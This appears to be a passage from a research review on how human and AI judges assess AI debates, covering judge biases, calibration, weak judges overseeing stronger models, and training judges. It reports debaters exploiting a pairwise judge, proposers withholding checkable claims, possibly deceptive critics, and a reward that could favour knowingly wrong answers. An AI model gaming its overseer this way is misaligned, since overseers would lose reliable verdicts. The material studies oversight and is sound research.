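In the lease debate, strict matching would give the wrong result, because the judge wrote 15 May and so would accept the proposer's 15 May whatever the critic said. For debates, the first answer is more useful as a record of the judge's initial view, which the judge can revise after hearing the arguments.

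### Does committing first make people stubborn?

A person who has written down an answer may start defending it. Experiments on people who receive AI advice give some idea of how serious this problem is, although most involve a single adviser.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios either before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Half of the recommendations were misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, people who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer, which would raise a 40% success rate to 56%. When it was good, they did slightly worse. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss.

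In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong support harmed their judgments more when they saw it before judging. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. People who gave one estimate before seeing an algorithm's assessment and another afterwards were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw the assessment first and those who never saw it.

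The timing of AI advice does not always matter. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* varied how and when people saw the advice and found no significant effect on their performance.

The closest evidence from debate is the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which all 92 judges gave an answer and their confidence in it before reading the arguments. Some still changed their answers afterwards, mostly from wrong to right. The experiment cannot show whether answering first helped, because every judge did so.

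Answering first probably helps human judges, mainly by protecting them from a persuasive wrong argument. Noting in advance what would change their answer, as the judge of the lease did, might reduce any stubbornness, but these experiments did not test this.

### Finding the real disagreement

The judge can list what each side claims, cross out whatever both accept, and look for the remaining claim that would settle the question. In the lease debate, both sides accept the date of the notice and the two-month requirement. They disagree about whether the two months can start in the middle of March, which depends on whether clause 14 applies to notice. Much of the proposer's argument was about clause 9, which does not affect this point.

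A judge can look in the right place and still reach the wrong verdict by asking the wrong question. A faulty program in Gozel's interval task merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4, which do not touch. The judge found the line responsible and described correctly what it did, but misunderstood "touching" and gave the line's behavior as a reason for a perfect score. Asking whether 2 and 3 are the same point would have distinguished this program from a correct one.

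If the disagreement remains unclear, the judge could ask the debaters about it, though routine questioning has not helped much. It made no difference to the human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues, and AI judges tended to do slightly worse when another model questioned the debaters between rounds. An opponent may already raise most of the points a judge would ask about.

Questions seem more useful when the judge has misunderstood the task. In Irving and Askell's informal debate, a layperson picked the liar because of such a misunderstanding. Questions may also help more in consultancy, where nobody else challenges the speaker. Khan and colleagues found that consultants arguing for wrong answers became less persuasive to AI judges with additional rounds of questioning.

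### Checking claims against the evidence

The judge opens the lease at clause 14, which begins "In this lease", so its definition is not limited to rent. Clause 9 does exist, but it only sets the day notice takes effect and doesn't turn the second half of March into a full month. The proposer named no court case, so the judge gives no weight to the remark about courts.

Verified quotations make this step much easier. When Khan and colleagues removed them, AI judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. In the main experiments, software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, but AI judges sometimes believed the unverified ones despite instructions not to. A developer could remove unverified quotations before the judge sees them.

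Verifying a quotation only shows that the words appear in the source. A debater can still leave out the next sentence or quote an irrelevant clause, so the judge should read the surrounding text whenever the source is available.

Judges may also check a convenient summary instead of the source. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), AI judges looking for out-of-date documents received a record along with the texts. When the record had gaps, they missed faults that they had caught from the texts alone. Three of the four judges caught most of these faults again when they were warned that the record might be incomplete, or when it was presented as less authoritative. But they also raised false alarms again, which suggests that they had switched to trusting the texts instead of weighing them against the record in each case.

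A judge may check the evidence correctly and still ignore the result. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges assessing the same database transfer. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false "expert" assessment and still judged the transfer a failure. A judge should therefore write down what each check showed before returning to the debaters' opinions. This is especially important when the critic sounds more expert than the judge, since some AI judges summarize critics' claims without checking them.

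### Discounting length and emphasis

Khan and colleagues held a tournament in which debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Ratings rose with length, and AI judges favored longer arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers limited the number of words.

A judge who receives arguments of unequal length can reduce each to its claim and evidence. The proposer's case becomes "months run from the date of notice, and the definition in clause 14 covers only rent". The critic's becomes "clause 14 defines a calendar month, so notice runs through April and May". Once the judge removes "obviously" and the appeal to the courts, the two cases are about the same length, and the judge has already found part of the proposer's case to be false.

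Telling a judge to ignore an influence may not work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), earlier scores affected AI judges' later scores. The researchers tried step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning on one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect. It is safer to hide earlier scores and other judges' verdicts until the judge has finished.

### Correcting for speaking order

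In a sequential debate, the second speaker in each round can respond to what the first has just said. This gives it an extra chance to attack, and the first speaker can't answer its final statement.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge and six pairings of debaters to measure the advantage of speaking second. Each pairing produced 290 verdicts. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 and only rarely more than about 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half. The questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no correct answers, so the experiment could not show how many wrong verdicts the advantage causes. It also had no human judges.

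The simplest way to reduce the effect of speaking order is to have both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The judge can then read the debate twice, the second time with the speakers in reverse order, and average the two verdicts. If a judge gives answer A a 70% chance when A's arguments come second and 50% when they come first, the average is 60%, and the 20-point difference shows how strongly order affects this judge. If the debaters take turns instead, reversing the transcript would put replies before the statements they answer, so the debaters have to hold a second debate with the other side opening.

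A person who reads the debate a second time will remember the first reading. Khan and colleagues found that order had little effect on human judges of debates, so it may be enough for them to disregard any new claim in the last statement or let the other side answer it. In the lease debate, the critic mentioned the landlord's email only at the end. The judge has not seen the email and the proposer had no chance to respond, so it should not count toward the verdict.

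### Stating a confidence and abstaining

After the checks, the judge is 90% confident that the tenancy ends on 31 May. The remaining doubt is that local law might override the lease, which neither debater discussed.

How confident a judge should be before giving a verdict depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a right verdict be worth 1, a wrong one cost *k*, and abstaining be worth 0. A judge with confidence *p* expects to gain

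*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the judge should abstain below 75%.

This calculation works only if the judge's stated confidence is accurate. Carro and colleagues (2026) pooled human verdicts from their debate and deliberation experiments and measured accuracy after discarding those below various confidence levels. Accuracy was 61.3% with all verdicts included, 74.0% with a minimum confidence of 75 out of 100, and 75.0% with a minimum of 85. The 85 minimum kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. These figures imply that about 56% of the verdicts it discarded were right, which is not much better than guessing.

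People who reported a confidence of 85 or more were right only three times out of four. A developer who needs 75% accuracy from judges like these would have to require a stated confidence well above 75. Khan and colleagues' judges, who had practiced for weeks and could rely on verified quotations, were 94% accurate at a threshold of 75%. A developer therefore has to set the threshold by testing the judges on similar questions.

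Stated confidence is a poorer guide to when some AI judges should abstain. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet remained more than 98% confident. For such a judge, a verdict that changes with the order of the answers is a better reason to abstain than low stated confidence.

When the judge abstains during debate training, the developer can exclude the debate from training or split the reward evenly between the debaters. Either choice gives a debater that is likely to lose an incentive to confuse the judge, because an abstention is better for it than a loss. The developer should check whether abstentions become more common as training continues.

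If a verdict requires 75% confidence, the judge of the lease debate rules for the critic. If the lease had not defined a calendar month, the judge might have ended up only 60% confident in one date or the other, and should then have given no verdict.

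## When an AI model can judge a stronger one

Debate training uses more verdicts than people can easily supply. Paying lay judges for 10,000 verdicts would cost about $50,000. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had AI models compare pairs of chatbot answers for roughly $0.001 to $0.015 per verdict, or $10 to $150 for 10,000. A debate takes longer to read than two chatbot answers, but even at ten times the price, an AI judge would cost far less than a person. The difference also affects how many decisions researchers collect. Carro and colleagues collected 507 from people and more than 75,000 from AI models.

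The AI judge in these experiments is usually weaker than the debaters because it stands in for a person overseeing a more capable system. A developer who wants such a judge needs to know whether a model can judge stronger debaters without being trained to do so.

### The first broad test

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate against itself on nine tasks, with four models as judges. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, such as mathematics and logic, debate lowered the accuracy of the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, compared with answering alone. It helped GPT-3.5 (*p* = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (*p* = 0.1). Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

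This suggests that debate helps judges of middling ability, who can follow the arguments but still have something to learn from them. But one modest gain among four judges is weak evidence for that. Showing the judges worked examples didn't help, and asking them to reason step by step either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weak judges who reasoned for themselves ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

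### Which judges gained from a critic

Elasky and colleagues revisited debates in which nothing is hidden from the judge, using newer models and harder problems. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They tested this setup on 976 programming tasks and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with open consultancy as the baseline.

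| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
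| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings. With the simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points overall. The changes in the other two pairings were not significant, although the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

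The critic mostly helped by exposing wrong answers. When the judge in the larger Qwen pair could read the critic's opening statement as well as the answer, its acceptance of wrong answers fell by 35 percentage points and its acceptance of correct ones rose slightly. Opus 4.5, by contrast, had been rejecting too many correct answers. The critic's statement raised its acceptance of correct answers by 33 points and of wrong ones by 8.5.

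Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the pairings that gained from those that didn't. One is that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does. They compared the macro-F1 of the critic's own agree-or-disagree verdicts with that of a judge that saw only the answer. The critic was well ahead in the three pairings that gained, but led by only 0.7 points in the smaller Qwen pair and was slightly behind in the gpt-oss pair. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough.

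The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims, not merely report them. This might mean applying the critic's proposed rule to the example grids in a puzzle, or tracing the critic's counterexample through the code in a programming task. The checking rates in the table come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

Neither condition was met in the two pairings that showed no gain, so the experiment can't show whether missing only one would also have prevented a gain. A critic that is no more accurate than the judge might still help by finding errors the judge misses, provided the judge checks its objections.

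Rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict. In the pairings that gained, the verdict was the same 94% to 99% of the time whether the judge read the full debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement. One answer and one critique may therefore be enough for a single verdict.

A stronger judge has less to gain from debate. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model raised the consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.81, while the debate score stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 3.3 and was no longer significant with the simpler prompt. A small benefit from debate can therefore mean the judge is already good, so a developer should compare judges' final scores as well as their gains.

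### How much of the judging the critic does

In the three pairings that gained, the judge's final macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. The judge had mostly adopted the critic's verdicts. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update that added mathematics problems, compared the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss, it fell from 0.90 to 0.56. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues concluded that much of the judging was probably "rubber stamping".

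With mathematics included, debate beat open consultancy in five of eight pairings. One of the new gains came from the gpt-oss judge, which scored 0.75 on mathematics with debate and 0.68 with consultancy. But it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the proposed answer, so debate protected the judge from a misleading consultant without improving on its score with no discussion.

A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 might favor debate because consultancy makes judges agree too often. Elasky and colleagues replied that balanced accuracy had risen by 13 to 14 points in the three original pairings that gained and by about 1 point or less in the other two. The commenter also objected that the critic could agree with the proposer, which makes the protocol closer to an assisted grader than an adversarial debate, and this objection is harder to answer. The results show that a sincere critic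 can help some judges, but a critic rewarded for winning may be much less reliable.

### A check before use

A developer can turn these findings into a test using proposed answers already known to be right or wrong, on questions like those the judge will face. For each answer, the developer records the judge's verdict without the critique, the critic's verdict, and the judge's verdict after reading the critique.

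Suppose there are 500 correct answers and 500 wrong ones. Alone, the judge accepts 450 of the correct answers and 300 of the wrong ones, so its TPR − FPR is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The critic endorses 460 correct answers and 125 wrong ones, for a score of 0.67, so its statements could help the judge. After reading them, the judge accepts 455 correct answers and 150 wrong ones, and its score rises to 0.61.

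The developer then looks at the 165 answers that the critic got wrong. If the judge repeated 155 of those mistakes, it is relaying the critic's opinion. That does little harm while the critic is sincere and accurate, but it gives no protection if training later makes the critic deceptive. The developer can test for this directly by giving the judge false objections to correct answers and false endorsements of wrong ones. Reading a sample of the judge's explanations will show whether it traced the code or tried the counterexample.

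The judge's prompt should be part of the test. The simpler prompt that helped the Qwen judge in consultancy lowered the gpt-oss judge's score with debate by 5.5 points. With that prompt, software could read only 87% of the gpt-oss judge's debate verdicts, down from over 99%, so some of the loss may have come from formatting. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, recommend logging every unreadable reply. In their experiment with judges debating each other, the software counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and kept no record of it, so they could not tell how much of an improvement of up to 32 points came from the discussion.

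With about 1,000 problems, Elasky and colleagues could detect macro-F1 changes of roughly 3 to 5 points in the pairings that showed no gain. A test with a quarter as many problems could detect changes of about 7 to 9 points, so it could find a large benefit but not rule out a small one.

Five pairings are also too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. If three pairings gain and two don't, an irrelevant property has a one in ten chance of ranking all three above the other two. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, and every judge came from the same model family as its debaters. A model that meets the conditions is worth testing, but the test is still needed to find out whether its verdicts improve.

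### Judges who know the answer already

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges on the kind of debate their human judges had read. Each AI judge answered before and after reading about 200 debates. The table gives the results for the five proprietary models and one small open model.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
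| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 was the only judge that improved significantly, and debate removed more than a third of its errors. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell to about chance. Two other small open models also did worse after the debates, though not significantly.

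Most of the proprietary models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it. Carro and colleagues therefore ran a second test. To mirror the human experiment, they wrote a general belief about the topic into the judge's instructions, which was true in half the cases and false in the rest.

Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept the belief it was given. When that belief was false, it was right 13% of the time before debate and 8% afterward, whereas people who began with a false belief had improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% when given a false belief. GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%, although it had gained from debate when it wasn't given a belief. Averaged over true and false beliefs, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly.

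An implanted belief is an imperfect substitute for a real one. Carro and colleagues told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false answer may have been following the first instruction. For the open models, they also tried altering their internal activity to strengthen the belief, but debate produced no significant gain with any method.

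### Biases that affect debates

The word limits described earlier guard against judges who prefer long arguments, but not every model has that preference. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, with one answer in each pair padded to nearly three times the length. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. A developer can remove formatting before the judge reads the debate.

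Speaking order matters more for some models than others. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four older open model families on pairs of answers shown in both orders. The judges chose a different winner 55% of the time when the order changed. Random noise can't explain this, because a judge that picks one answer with probability *q*, independently in each order, changes its choice with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 50%. The judges must often have chosen by position rather than by answer.

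Stronger judges are still affected by order, though less than weaker ones. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest model and 15% from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest. Newer MiniMax releases were not reliably more accurate than earlier ones, so a developer who updates the judge should repeat the tests.

AI judges also tend to favor text from related models. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Gemma answers received 54% support from the Gemma judge and 46% from the others. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the same kind of preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

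Hiding the author's name does little to prevent this, removing only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. Familiar wording may be part of the cause, since Awuni and colleagues found that judges could more easily predict text from their own model family. Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough either, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

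When both debaters are copies of one model, a judge's preference for its own model family gives neither an obvious advantage. The preference matters more when the debaters come from different families. Kenton and colleagues suspected this bias in 2024, when Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability suggested. A judge related to the debaters may also share their blind spots. If the proposer, critic and judge all misunderstand the same concept, the critic won't raise the error and the judge won't notice that the objection is missing. Testing judges from at least two families would show whether this is happening.

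### Long lists of rules

A judge's instructions and the task under debate may each contain many requirements. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested how the number of requirements affects the verdict. Six AI judges decided whether 500 chatbot exchanges broke any of 57 rules taken from a simplified version of OpenAI's guidelines for its models. The judges saw the rules both one at a time and all together.

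In one exchange, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it saw all 57 rules. The verdict on a whole list of rules contradicted the verdicts on each rule alone in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

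Some of that increase comes from errors adding up across rules. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time for each rule, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one false violation in 2% of exchanges with two rules and 44% with 57. So the separate verdicts are not always right. But Liao and colleagues also compared verdicts on the same rule when it was judged alone and when it was judged within the full list. Depending on the judge, these verdicts differed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always because the judge was more lenient with the full list. Many of the largest shifts were on rules about style, such as being warm, but some were on rules about preventing harm.

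In a debate, this leniency would favor a proposer whose answer breaks one requirement out of many. When a critic identifies the requirement, the developer can ask the judge about it alone. Telling the judge to give a verdict on every rule is less dependable, since it reduced the contradictions for three models but increased them for two. Post-training can also reduce the contradictions.

### Rating speeches as people do

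Another possible test of an AI judge is whether it agrees with human judges. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

Larger models generally ranked the speeches more as people did, while models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also did poorly, so size and reputation did not fully predict how well a model judged. Strong judges often ranked speeches as people did but gave lower scores. For example, Qwen-72B gave human experts' speeches about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by the old model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people had. A developer who only needs a winner can rely on the ranking, but one who accepts answers above a certain score has to set that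 score separately for each judge.

This benchmark measures whether a model and people rate the same speeches as persuasive, but a persuasive speech can defend a false claim. No opponent answered the speeches, so the raters never had to decide whether a rebuttal succeeded. The best AI judges rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of human experts. GPT-4.1 may write better speeches, or the judges may favor AI writing, and Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the new speeches to help them tell which.

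### Why people and models may respond differently

Human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues improved after reading debates, but most AI judges gained little from the same kind of debate. The most likely reason is that the models had already learned many of the relevant facts in training, and debate may work best when it supplies missing facts. AI judges in the hidden-story experiments started near 50% and gained much more.

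Differences in ability may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to learn much from them, and the small open models may have been too weak to evaluate their arguments. But people presumably knew the least about these topics and still improved, so ability on benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, which leaves them unprepared to weigh opposing cases. People have more practice at hearing both sides of a disagreement.

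Some of the contrast may come from guessing. Judges who pick answers at random end at about 50%. That would be a gain for the people, who started at 41%, and a loss for a model that started at 72%.

Replacing an AI judge that fails the check with a person is not always safe. In the detective debates of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the most confident human judges were right less than half the time, and knowing about the bias used in a debate did not help them resist it. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy in debate but was still much more accurate than people. But that lead comes largely from remembered facts, so it may disappear on questions the model cannot already answer, which are the ones where a developer most needs a judge.

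## How to train an AI judge

A developer whose model fails that check can look for a better model or train this one. To train it, the developer has to decide what the judge should output, which examples it should learn from and how it should learn from them. The developer then has to test whether the judge has improved on debates unlike those examples.

### Probabilities or better arguments

The judge can report the probability that an answer is correct, or it can decide which side argued better. A probability converts directly into a reward. If the judge gives the answer a 70% chance of being correct, the proposer receives 0.7 and the critic 0.3.

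A probability from the judge tells the debaters more than a verdict alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared four ways of turning the judge's output into a reward. Debaters trained on the judge's probability, its logarithm or the logarithm of the odds all beat debaters trained on verdicts alone. The plain probability did best, though the other two won just over 40% of their debates against it. These win rates show how persuasive the debaters became, not how truthful.

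Proper scoring rules can train an AI judge to report honest probabilities, as they encourage people to do, but different rules can produce models with different strengths. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five of these rules to train models to predict real events. The model trained on the Brier score was best at separating events that happened from events that didn't, while the one trained on the logarithmic score was best calibrated.

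The choice of rule matters more when the judge also has to produce its own answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward designed by Damani and colleagues at MIT for models that give an answer and a confidence:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. A model that has a chance *p* of being right, and says so honestly, expects *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². It therefore always does best by giving the answer it thinks likeliest. If the penalty were logarithmic, the same model would expect *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below about 65%. On hard questions, the model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with a confidence of zero, which costs nothing.

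Rewarding the better argument can make the judge's job easier. In their 2026 debate training, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to consider only whether the final answer was correct. Flawed reasoning can still reach a right answer, so a judge that found a flaw might still have to solve the problem itself. That is much harder than confirming one error, and it loses part of the advantage that debate is supposed to offer.

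But a judge's preference between two arguments may have little to do with the truth. In a preliminary experiment without a critic, the same researchers showed the judge two solutions at a time and rewarded the one it preferred. The model writing the solutions learned to exploit this judge faster than it exploited a judge that assessed one solution at a time, because the preferences of the judge comparing pairs depended on things other than correctness.

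### When an honest judge gives poor incentives

A judge that always reports its true belief can still give debaters little reason to argue well. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the debate is about the sum of a long list. As in the debate about prime numbers, the proposer should state the total for each half, so the debaters can narrow their dispute to two numbers the judge can add.

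Early in training, neither debater is reliable. An honest judge has no reason to believe the proposer's subtotals, so the proposer gains nothing by stating them. The critic also gains little by exposing a mistake, because the total can be correct even if the argument for it is faulty.

Late in training, the proposer is usually right, so an honest judge favors it before reading the debate. The proposer can then refuse to give subtotals, which would only give the critic something to attack, and still win because the judge already expects it to be right.

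Suppose the proposer's arguments are convincing for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A convincing argument multiplies an honest judge's odds that the answer is right by 4, and an unconvincing one divides them by 4. The table shows the average rewards from a judge that also knows how often the proposer is right.

| Proposer's record and arguments | Average reward for a right answer | Average reward for a wrong answer | Difference |
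|---|---|---|---|
| Right 50% of the time, gives arguments | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.360 |
| Right 95% of the time, gives arguments | 0.955 | 0.858 | 0.097 |
| Right 95% of the time, gives nothing to check | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 |

The judge is perfectly calibrated in every row, but in the last one the proposer has no incentive to be right.

Some simple alternative judging rules fail too. If the judge accepts every statement that nobody has refuted, debaters compete to have the last word. If the first debater to say something false loses, the safest strategy is to avoid making claims that anyone can check.

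The best approach is to have the judge consider whether each claim could have survived a challenge. If the opponent lets a claim pass with *N* turns left, the judge assumes that the debater could have defended it for *N* turns. If the opponent disputes a claim, the debate narrows to that claim, and the judge rules only on it. When no turns are left, the judge gives its best guess. Under this rule, a proposer who states subtotals beats one who withholds them, and false subtotals start to lose once the critic learns to challenge them.

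This rule assumes competent debaters, so it is unjustified at the start of training. The main unsolved part of the proposal is how much a judge should infer from the fact that a claim can survive *N* turns.

The proposer's reputation is easier to deal with. A developer can assign opposite answers to two identical debaters, or train the judge on debates in which exactly half the proposals are right, so that the judge has to rely on the arguments. Anyone who later needs the true probability can adjust the judge's odds for the proposer's record. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, they would multiply the judge's odds that the proposal is right by 19.

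### Learning from known answers

The most direct way to train a judge is to show it debates along with the correct answers. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did this with versions of Claude 2. Two debaters each wrote one statement about a story hidden from the judge, without reading the other's statement. The debaters learned from the judge's preferences through reinforcement learning, and the judge learned to predict the correct answer from their statements.

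Training raised the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. Each version of the judge faced the same pool of debaters, so the improvement came from the judge. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the debaters' statements, stayed at about 67%, which shows that the first had not just become better at guessing from the questions. The trained judge also did better when one debater was stronger than the other. But there was no clear sign that judges became more accurate when both debaters improved, as debate requires in the long run.

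If a model already distinguishes right answers from wrong ones fairly well, a few known answers may be enough to correct its confidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. It outputs a probability without writing any reasoning. They asked it each question with the answer options in both orders, averaged the results to get *p*, and adjusted the average with

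*r* = σ(*A* · logit(*p*) + *B*),

where σ turns the adjusted log odds back into a probability. Only *A* and *B* came from the labeled examples, of which they used 1,024, although about 100 were enough in their other tests.

They then used *r* as the reward for training a small model on math problems. The small model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a copy trained on the correct answers. When they trained the small model only on problems it had mostly failed before, the judge became overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right when only 17% were. The judge was about 15 times the size of the model it supervised and read no debates, so the experiment does not show that a weak judge could do the same for a strong debater.

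### Learning from human verdicts

Human verdicts can train a judge on questions without an answer key. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on people's verdicts and confidence ratings from the two hidden-story experiments of 2023 and 2024. The data consisted of 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts, and the researchers estimated that people had chosen the wrong answer in roughly 10% of them.

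The original model was a poor source of rewards because it was overconfident when asked for a probability and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and better calibrated. The best-calibrated probabilities were those the model assigned to each debater's name as the next word, not the percentages it wrote down.

Random mistakes in the human verdicts do little harm. Suppose people choose wrongly 10% of the time, regardless of the arguments. A judge that learns to predict their verdicts will report 0.1 + 0.8*p* when the true probability is *p*. It will give 90% when it should give 100%, but it will still favor the right answer, and a developer can reverse the formula to recover *p*. Systematic errors can make the judge favor wrong answers. If people accept 80% of the wrong answers that cite a textbook, the judge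 will learn to give those answers an 80% chance of being right.

The fine-tuned judge was good enough to show that training the debaters helped, even though it had not been trained on their debates. But it may not have learned to follow a dispute. Across all stages of training, its accuracy was 68% with a single consultant, 75% when it read two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, and 77% with debate. It was just as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from seeing evidence for both answers, and little or none came from the rebuttals.

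### If the truth is available, why hold a debate?

Debate is meant for questions without known answers, so those questions cannot supply the labels for training a judge. But training the judge on questions with known answers seems to make debate unnecessary, because a developer who has the answers could reward the proposer for matching them. Kenton and colleagues say that developers would do this.

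Developers can train a judge on questions with known answers, then use it on questions whose answers are unknown. This works only if the judging skill transfers. A judge that has learned to test a counterexample or notice a missing case in mathematics might do the same in an argument about a policy. But it might instead have learned what correct math solutions usually look like, which wouldn't help it judge the policy argument.

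Some evidence suggests that scoring skill transfers within mathematics. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that a model trained to score math solutions can carry that skill over to problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. The paper still recommends combining such scores with exact checks, because neither was sufficient alone.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) shows what a developer could gain by using a language model to judge answers during training. A model trained on easily checked problems with an exact answer checker scored 39.63 in later tests. Replacing the checker with a language model's judgments raised the score to 41.18, and switching to hard-to-check problems raised it to 43.41. Training with the exact checker gave worse results on the hard-to-check problems than on the easy ones because the checker made more mistakes.

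For debate, Radhakrishnan proposed a stricter test. The developer first trains the judge and debaters on several tasks with known answers, then freezes the judge and moves to a new kind of task. The debaters continue to train, but the developer uses the new task's answers only for scoring. If judging skill has carried over, the frozen judge's accuracy should rise as the debaters learn to argue about the new subject. Radhakrishnan had too few suitable tasks to run this test.

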